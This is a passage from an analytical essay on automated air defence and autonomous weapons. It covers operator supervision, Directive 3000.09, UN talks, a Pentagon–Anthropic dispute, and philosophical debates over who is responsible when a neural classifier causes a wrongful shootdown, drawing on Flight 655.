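Bode and Watts looked for a wider pattern in 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 countries have operated. Eleven are short-range weapons that protect ships or bases, 11 defend larger areas, and six are designed to counter ballistic missiles. For each system, they recorded what it could do automatically and, where possible, how quickly it reacted and how many targets it could handle.

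Bode and Watts found that successive upgrades had moved operators from active control to passive supervision. In automatic mode, several of the short-range weapons take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. In that time an operator may be able to press a stop button, but can hardly compare the target with a flight schedule. They concluded that operators had been left with "minimal but impossibly complex roles", and that governments were coming to treat such roles as normal without having openly agreed to them.

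The evidence for this trend comes from public sources, including manufacturers' advertising, which may exaggerate what a weapon can do. Capabilities and rules for firing are often secret, and operators may seldom use a system's automatic mode. Bode and Watts describe the entries in their catalogue as indicative. They chose some systems because of well-known disasters, and did not count how often a supervisor prevented one. The catalogue is therefore good evidence of how little time the designs can leave people, but not of how often supervision fails.

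Under one proposal, human control requires an operator to understand how the system picks targets, understand the situation around it, and be able to scrutinise its choices. The first requirement is the hardest to meet with a neural network.

### The case for letting the machine fire

Defenders of automation can point out that people misidentify aircraft even when machines play little part in the decision. In January 2020 an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1 missile system shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iranian officers said the crew had mistaken it for a cruise missile, had about ten seconds to decide and could not reach their commanders. Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, because the automatic classifier would not have confused an airliner with a cruise missile, which flies very differently. If so, the machine's criteria might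 have been safer than the crew's judgement.

People can also die when a crew hesitates to fire. In May 1987 the frigate *Stark* tracked an Iraqi jet over the Persian Gulf without firing at it. The jet hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The *Vincennes* crew had that attack in mind a year later.

The Defense Science Board (1996) considered both dangers in a study of how forces tell friend from enemy. If a commander forbids all firing, the force shoots none of its own people but loses many to the enemy. If the force fires at everything, it loses more people to its own weapons. Suppose a force would lose 40 people to enemy fire and none to friendly fire under strict rules, 15 and 5 under moderate rules, and 5 and 30 under loose rules. The moderate rules have the lowest total, 20, despite some deaths from friendly fire. Better identification would allow bolder rules with fewer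 mistakes, and the board thought that combining so much information was becoming too much for people. However, the board's curves count only a force's own casualties, so they would not include the passengers of Flight 655.

The strongest reason for a supervised automatic mode is the threat of a saturation attack, in which an enemy sends more missiles than the defenders can consider one by one. If 12 missiles need a decision within 30 seconds, a single operator has two and a half seconds for each. Requiring consent for every shot would mean not firing at some of them. After the 2003 shootdowns, new rules required Patriot crews to get permission from an air force authority before engaging. Hawley wrote that this "took Patriot out of the fight", since ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission.

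This reasoning supports firing automatically at ballistic missiles much more than at aircraft. The *Vincennes* faced one aircraft, flying at less than 400 knots, and had several minutes to decide. A defence could fire automatically only at objects too fast to be airliners and require human consent for everything else, though cruise missiles can fly at an airliner's speed.

### The rules and the dispute in 2026

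The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve every shot. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials. Supervised systems that protect crewed bases and ships from sudden or saturation attacks are exempt from this approval if they target objects and not people. The exemption covers much of air defence. The directive also calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand, but sets no minimum time for a decision.

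Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference due in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a few governments can block a binding text that most others want. No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. Bode and Watts, who favour one, warn that a rule requiring human control could mean little if governments let existing air defence practice define it.

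A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic has raised the question of who may limit the military's use of AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to run weapons without human involvement, but accepted that national defence might one day require such weapons. Pentagon officials said they did not want to use the models in either way, but that a supplier could not restrict lawful military uses.

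The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), describes two conflicting judgments. In August a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026), and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

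## Who would answer for a wrongful shootdown

Suppose an air force has bought a neural network that classifies aircraft. A contractor chose the recordings it learned from, a testing office approved it, and a general ordered the batteries to run in supervised automatic mode. One night the network labels a climbing airliner as hostile. The lieutenant supervising the battery has nine seconds to decide, sees nothing on the screen that contradicts the label, and lets the battery fire, killing everyone aboard.

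Writers on computer ethics in the 1990s worried that nobody would answer for deaths like these. Some later philosophers argued that nobody could fairly be made to answer for them. Whether that is true depends partly on what it means to answer for a death.

### Four senses of responsibility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that moral responsibility overlaps with accountability, liability, blame and causation, and that philosophers still disagree about what separates it from other kinds of responsibility. The airliner case involves at least four senses of responsibility, and a party can be responsible in one sense but not another.

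The deaths had many causes, most of which involve no fault. The battery would not have fired without the network's label, but the contractor's choice of recordings, the general's order, the lieutenant's inaction and the airliner's departure time were also causes.

Blame requires a fault. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes this from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom people are to blame for a harm if they caused it by a faulty action. Devitt (2022), who studies military AI at the University of Queensland, adds that they must have understood the situation, been able to intervene and been free to decide. The lieutenant hardly understood the situation. Devitt also distinguishes two kinds of unintended fault: recklessness, which is foreseeing a harm and doing nothing to prevent it, and negligence, which is failing to consider a probable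 harm. Using automatic mode beside an airport would be reckless if the general had read a report that the network confused climbing airliners with attack aircraft, and negligent if the general had never asked how the network treated airliners.

Legal liability depends on the legal system's rules. A court may make a manufacturer pay for a defective product even if nobody at the company was careless. It may also dismiss a claim against someone who was plainly at fault, for instance because the law protects armed forces from lawsuits.

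People can also owe an explanation. Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose a penalty. The general may owe a parliamentary committee an explanation without having done anything wrong. The passengers' families also have an obvious claim to one, but they may be citizens of another country, and the answers may be secret.

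"Nobody is responsible" can therefore be true in one sense and false in the other three.

### Lemmons and the booby trap

Lemmons (1985), the editor of the computer magazine BYTE, saw nothing new in the question. In *Autonomous Weapons and Human Responsibility*, published that January, he called autonomous weapons "glorified booby traps". He told the story of a school computer that gave some pupils their lunch hour at 8.30 in the morning. People blamed the computer, but someone had forgotten to tell it that lunch comes in the middle of the day. He thought the same applied to weapons. Because computers follow human instructions, he argued, the people who decide to deploy an autonomous weapon must answer for everything it does.

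Lemmons was writing about conventional programs, and the reasoning suits them. If Patriot's software classified an airliner as hostile because someone had typed in the wrong coordinates for a safe-passage corridor, an investigator could find the instruction and perhaps the person who typed it. A trained network contains no such instruction. People wrote the training procedure that the computer followed, but that procedure contained nothing about airliners, so an investigator could not trace it to anyone who decided that a climbing airliner should count as hostile.

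Lemmons's conclusion can be defended without that reason, because there is a better one in his own comparisons. A pit of sharpened stakes follows no instructions, and the man who digs it cannot know who will fall in. He is still to blame for the death, because he put something deadly where people would come. A terrorist who plants a time bomb murders its victims even if he meant to kill others. Both are responsible because they knowingly created a danger. A general who connects a fallible classifier to missiles near an air route also knowingly creates one.

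The comparison is limited because an air defence may save a city, which can justify some risk, whereas terrorists have no good purpose to weigh against the danger. "Everything" is also too broad. If the contractor secretly invented half the recordings, or an enemy transmitter caused the network to misidentify the airliner, the general might be blameless. Lemmons's rule works well for deciding who must explain and who must pay, but blaming someone still requires finding a fault.

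### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named four reasons why people were escaping responsibility for harm done by ordinary software: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later applied the list to machine learning.

**Many hands.** Large programs depend on other people's programs and hardware, and they have many contributors, none of whom makes all the decisions. Machine learning adds more contributors. One group turns the task into something a network can learn, another collects the data, and others choose a type of model, train it many times and keep the version that scores best on a measure they picked. Developers often start from a model that another company has already trained, which also had many contributors.

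These decisions can matter a great deal to an airliner. Suppose that a test set contains 9,000 military aircraft and 1,000 airliners, and that the developers must choose between two networks:

| | Military aircraft correct | Airliners correct | Overall | Airliners mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network X | 98% | 90% | 97.2% | 100 |
| Network Y | 97% | 98% | 97.1% | 20 |

A team that goes by overall accuracy will choose X, which mislabels five times as many airliners. Somebody made that mistake, even though it appears in no line of code. Someone also decided that one in ten aircraft in the test set should be an airliner. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing harm back to such decisions a difficult but solvable technical problem. Investigators would need records of who chose the data and the measure, and why.

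Researchers are further back in the chain of responsibility. *Computing, research, and war*, by computer scientists who had taught a course on military computing at the University of California, Irvine, in 1987, argued that specialised knowledge is a form of power and brings responsibilities. They asked colleagues to examine openly what military money paid for, but did not ask them to refuse it.

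**Bugs.** Nissenbaum objected to programmers who treated errors as a natural hazard for which nobody answers. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, since some errors are expected. Developers even distrust a model that is always right, because it has probably memorised its training set. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with a promised accuracy of 94 per cent. If it reaches that figure, its developers can describe each mistake as expected, and if it does worse, they can call the shortfall a bug. The maker of an aircraft classifier could likewise say that one mislabelled airliner in 10,000 was within the agreed limit. Even if that is true, people agreed to the limit and chose to connect a component with that error rate to a missile launcher.

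Once people have made the computer a scapegoat, they tend to stop looking for anyone else to blame. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. After Flight 655, Navy leaders feared for weeks that Aegis would get the blame, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, until leaked findings pointed to the crew.

Operators can be scapegoats too. Devitt warns that society will want to punish them after an accident, while those who create, deploy and maintain the system face little accountability. In 2023 an Iranian court sentenced ten members of the armed forces over the Ukrainian airliner shot down near Tehran, and the commander of the missile unit received the longest term. Relatives of the dead complained that the trial protected senior officials. In the classifier case, the lieutenant with nine seconds to decide would be the easiest person to punish.

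Software companies claimed the rights of owners but denied responsibility in their licence terms. Customers accepted these terms by opening a package or clicking a button. A trained network may have several owners if one company holds the weights, another holds the model they started from, and the government holds the recordings used to train it.

American law gives weapons makers further protection. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the United States and the companies that built Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case. American law bars claims against the government over combat activities in time of war, and the court held that the contractors were protected as well. Even if relatives could prove that a training set was defective, the same rule would probably bar their claim.

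All four barriers result from the way people build, sell and regulate software, so better records, contracts and laws could lower them. The argument for a responsibility gap is more radical, because its conclusion is that there may be nobody responsible for what a learning machine does.

### The responsibility gap

The best-known form of this argument came after the 1990s, when Matthias stated the general version in *The responsibility gap* (2004). With an ordinary machine, the operating manual divides responsibility between maker and user. The same is true of a candle, though its "manual" is only common knowledge. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that. The manual gives users control by describing what the machine will do, and with that control they take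 on responsibility.

A learning machine upsets this arrangement because nobody can specify in advance everything it will do. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns from experience which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. Its operator on Earth gave no such command. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle based its decision on what it had learned on Mars. Neither had enough control to be fairly blamed. Matthias discusses neural networks in particular, arguing that people can only infer from tests what a network has learned. He also lists missile targeting systems among the machines that act where their makers cannot observe them.

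Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the worry to war. The example is an aircraft controlled by a future artificial intelligence, which deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The argument runs as follows:

1. A war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. To kill people without anyone taking responsibility is to treat them like vermin.
2. The programmers are not responsible, unless they were negligent, because they could not predict or control a machine that learns and makes its own choices.
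3. The commander is not responsible, because the machine chose the target and the commander's orders did not determine the choice.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but understand too little to be responsible themselves. An army could declare the commander responsible, but it would then risk punishing an officer for something the officer could not control.

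Step 4 is hard to dispute for the kind of network that armed forces funded in the 1990s. Engineers can retrain or delete a network after a shootdown, but neither is a punishment. Sparrow's test is whether people would owe the machine compensation if it later turned out to be innocent, and nobody would owe compensation to a file of weights. The argument therefore depends on whether steps 2 and 3 hold.

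### How much foresight and control people would have

Sparrow's bomber has something like beliefs and values, and acts for its own reasons. The classifier in the airliner case only turns radar measurements into a label. Sparrow accepts that using a merely unpredictable weapon may be like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order takes responsibility for shells that land in the wrong place. By that standard, a misidentified airliner is like a stray shell, and there is no responsibility gap. Matthias's version of the gap could still cover the classifier, because it requires only that the behaviour was learned and that nobody could predict it.

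The general could not have predicted which airliner the network would mislabel, but could have predicted that it would mislabel some. If tests show an error rate of 1 in 10,000, and 50,000 airliners pass in a year, there will be five false labels on average. The chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.9999^50,000 ≈ 0.993

Matthias anticipated this reply and rejected it in a footnote, because a statistic does not rule out an error by the machine. But people often answer for risks that they know only as a rate, as when an artillery officer knows that one shell in 100 goes wide but not which one. A better objection would be that the rate itself is unknown, since peacetime tests are a poor guide to how the machine would perform in war. Even then, a general who uses the machine knowing that nobody has measured the risk has chosen to take it.

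The general and the engineers also had more control than the argument implies. In the small network, the airliner scored 0.533 and the threshold for "attack aircraft" was 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 would have spared the airliner, but the network would then have missed the fast, high attack aircraft that scored 0.545. Whoever set the threshold decided which mistake the system would make more often. Designers made the same kind of choice in one of Matthias's own examples, a network that looks for lung cancer cells. They made it favour false alarms because missing a cancer would be worse. In air defence, people also choose where the network operates, how long the override time lasts and whether automatic mode is on.

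The argument is stronger for a network that keeps learning in service, since it may behave in ways that no tester has seen. Matthias thought that useful machines would have to learn like this and that society could not do without them. That is doubtful for air defence, because hand-written software could already run a Patriot battery. If an air force could freeze the network's weights but doesn't, it has chosen to give up control.

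Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, use the comparison with child soldiers to argue against Sparrow. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in Uganda, abducted children and armed them. The children may not have been responsible for the killings they carried out, but Joseph Kony, the group's leader, certainly was. Giving a deadly task to someone unfit for it is itself a fault, just as it is negligent to let a learner drive alone. On this view, the less competent a network is, the clearer the case against whoever deployed it.

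### If everyone took proper care

That reply does not cover the case in which the data were good, the tests were thorough and the general had sound reasons for using automatic mode. Simpson and Müller accept that perhaps nobody would then be to blame. They compare the weapon to a bridge that meets a reasonable standard but collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years. Nobody is at fault, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere. Somebody may still owe compensation, just as a drug company may have to pay for a rare side effect even though it was right to sell the drug.

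Simpson and Müller set two conditions for a weapon's standard of reliability. The weapon must put civilians at less risk than human forces would, and that risk must be as low as the technology allows. A lower total number of deaths is not enough. They illustrate this with an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected.

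| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Unequal change | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | none for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |

The unequal change causes fewer deaths than the equal reduction, but they object to it because it puts a million people in five times as much danger for the benefit of the others. The unequal reduction is acceptable because it makes everybody safer. In air defence, a neural network that protects a city better but shoots down more airliners would fail this test, even if it saved lives overall. It would pass if it also mistook fewer airliners for enemy aircraft than human crews do.

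Nobody has good figures for how often either crews or networks would make that mistake in a future war, so an air force could seldom show that it had met the first condition. A single shootdown would not show that the true rate was higher than the approved one. If the approved rate is one false label in 10,000 airliners, and 10,000 have passed, one mistake is the expected number. Five mistakes would be strong evidence of a higher rate, since that many would occur by chance in fewer than one such period in 250. An air force cannot wait for five airliners to be shot down, so it would have to count the false labels that did not lead to a launch, which means somebody must check the labels in peacetime.

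Sparrow might object that this abandons the principle that someone must be responsible for every death, but he allows for accidents in which nobody is. He objects to weapons that typically cause such deaths, and a network whose mistakes can mostly be traced to someone's careless choice is not one of them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further in arguing that a responsibility gap, where one exists, is not necessarily a problem. That is easier to accept if the victims' families receive an explanation and compensation.

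### Commanders and states

Some philosophers think that armed forces can already close the gap. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command settles who is responsible. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that soldiers fight for the ends of a political community as well as their own, so their commanders always share responsibility for what the soldiers do.

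Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and sister. Before the crime, Green had mentioned four times in one mental health screening that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and his unit's leaders left him on duty. The leaders are no less guilty because Green was guilty too. Similarly, a commander who has seen a classifier mislabel airliners in exercises and still leaves it connected to the missiles is to blame for what follows. Schieman expects that commanders will need more foresight when machines are less predictable, and thinks that many people might share the blame for one wrongful death.

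The legal doctrine of command responsibility applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A network cannot commit a crime, and a lieutenant who honestly believed its label probably has not committed one either, because war crimes generally require intent. Prosecutors would have to charge the general for deploying the network, for instance with dereliction of duty under national military law. The same difficulty arises when a human crew makes an honest mistake.

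Another proposal is to name the responsible person beforehand. The Berlin Statement of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, demands that at least one person be personally responsible and legally accountable for each decision to use force. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay not endorsed by the committee, suggests that a commander could accept a calculated risk of machine error, much as commanders do when they send soldiers to fight. It would also let close-range defences fire automatically at incoming missiles, as long as their supervisors answer for failing to step in when they had signs of an error. Naming a person would settle who has to explain a shootdown but would not put that person at fault, and it could produce the unfairness to officers that Sparrow feared.

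A state can be responsible for a wrongful shootdown even if no individual is at fault. Under international law, it is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, even when they exceed their orders, and owes reparation if that conduct breached one of its obligations. That conduct includes switching a battery to automatic mode, whatever software the battery runs. The state might still argue that it made a reasonable mistake in self-defence. Victims' families usually depend on their own government to bring the claim.

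Through these routes, the contractor, the developers, the testing office, the general and the state could all bear some responsibility. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. That describes the airliner case better than Matthias's account does. But each party could blame the others, which again raises Nissenbaum's problem of many hands.

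### What followed Flight 655

The destruction of Flight 655 involved no neural network, so its aftermath shows how well the existing institutions dealt with a wrongful shootdown when people had made all the important judgements.

It was clear who had fired, and the Pentagon published a detailed account of how it happened, but blame was harder to assign. The investigators cleared Captain Rogers and recommended a letter of censure for Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, who coordinated the ship's air defences. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that they faulted Lustig for not adequately verifying the information he passed to Rogers. The Los Angeles Times' *1 Vincennes Officer May Be Disciplined in Disaster* reported that a Navy board had also considered action against officers as senior as Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded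 the task force in the Gulf, but decided against it.

Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci then withdrew the letter to Lustig. He and Admiral Crowe said that the mistakes did not result from negligence and that Iran bore a heavy responsibility for the deaths, the Los Angeles Times reported. No officer or sailor faced discipline, which surprised many naval officers, according to the newspaper's *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

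The Los Angeles Times' *Rogers Steps Down as Vincennes Skipper* reported that Rogers received the Legion of Merit for his service as commanding officer when he left the ship in 1989. The citation covered his whole command, including the day of the shootdown, and praised his "logical judgment". Lustig received two commendation medals.

Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay the families of 248 Iranian victims $61.8 million, at $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. It expressed deep regret but called the payment *ex gratia*, meaning it did not admit legal liability. The families also received an explanation, but no court ruled on whether the shootdown was unlawful.

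Carlucci and Crowe held that nobody was negligent. Either they were right and nobody was to blame for the deaths of 290 people, or someone was at fault and the Pentagon chose not to act on it. In both cases, people could escape blame for a wrongful shootdown long before anyone put a neural network in charge of identification.

A network could still make it harder to hold anyone responsible. In 1988 the investigators could question the man who reported a descent and the officer who passed the report on, and compare their testimony with the ship's recordings. If a network had identified the aircraft, the important mistakes might have occurred years earlier, in a contractor's choice of recordings or a developer's choice of threshold. Most of the people who made them would be civilians outside military discipline, and their records might be commercial secrets. An air force could reduce this difficulty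 by recording who chose the data, who set the threshold and who accepted the known error rate before it switches the system on. But the Navy disciplined nobody aboard the *Vincennes*, although it knew all their names, so these records would help only if somebody was willing to act on them.
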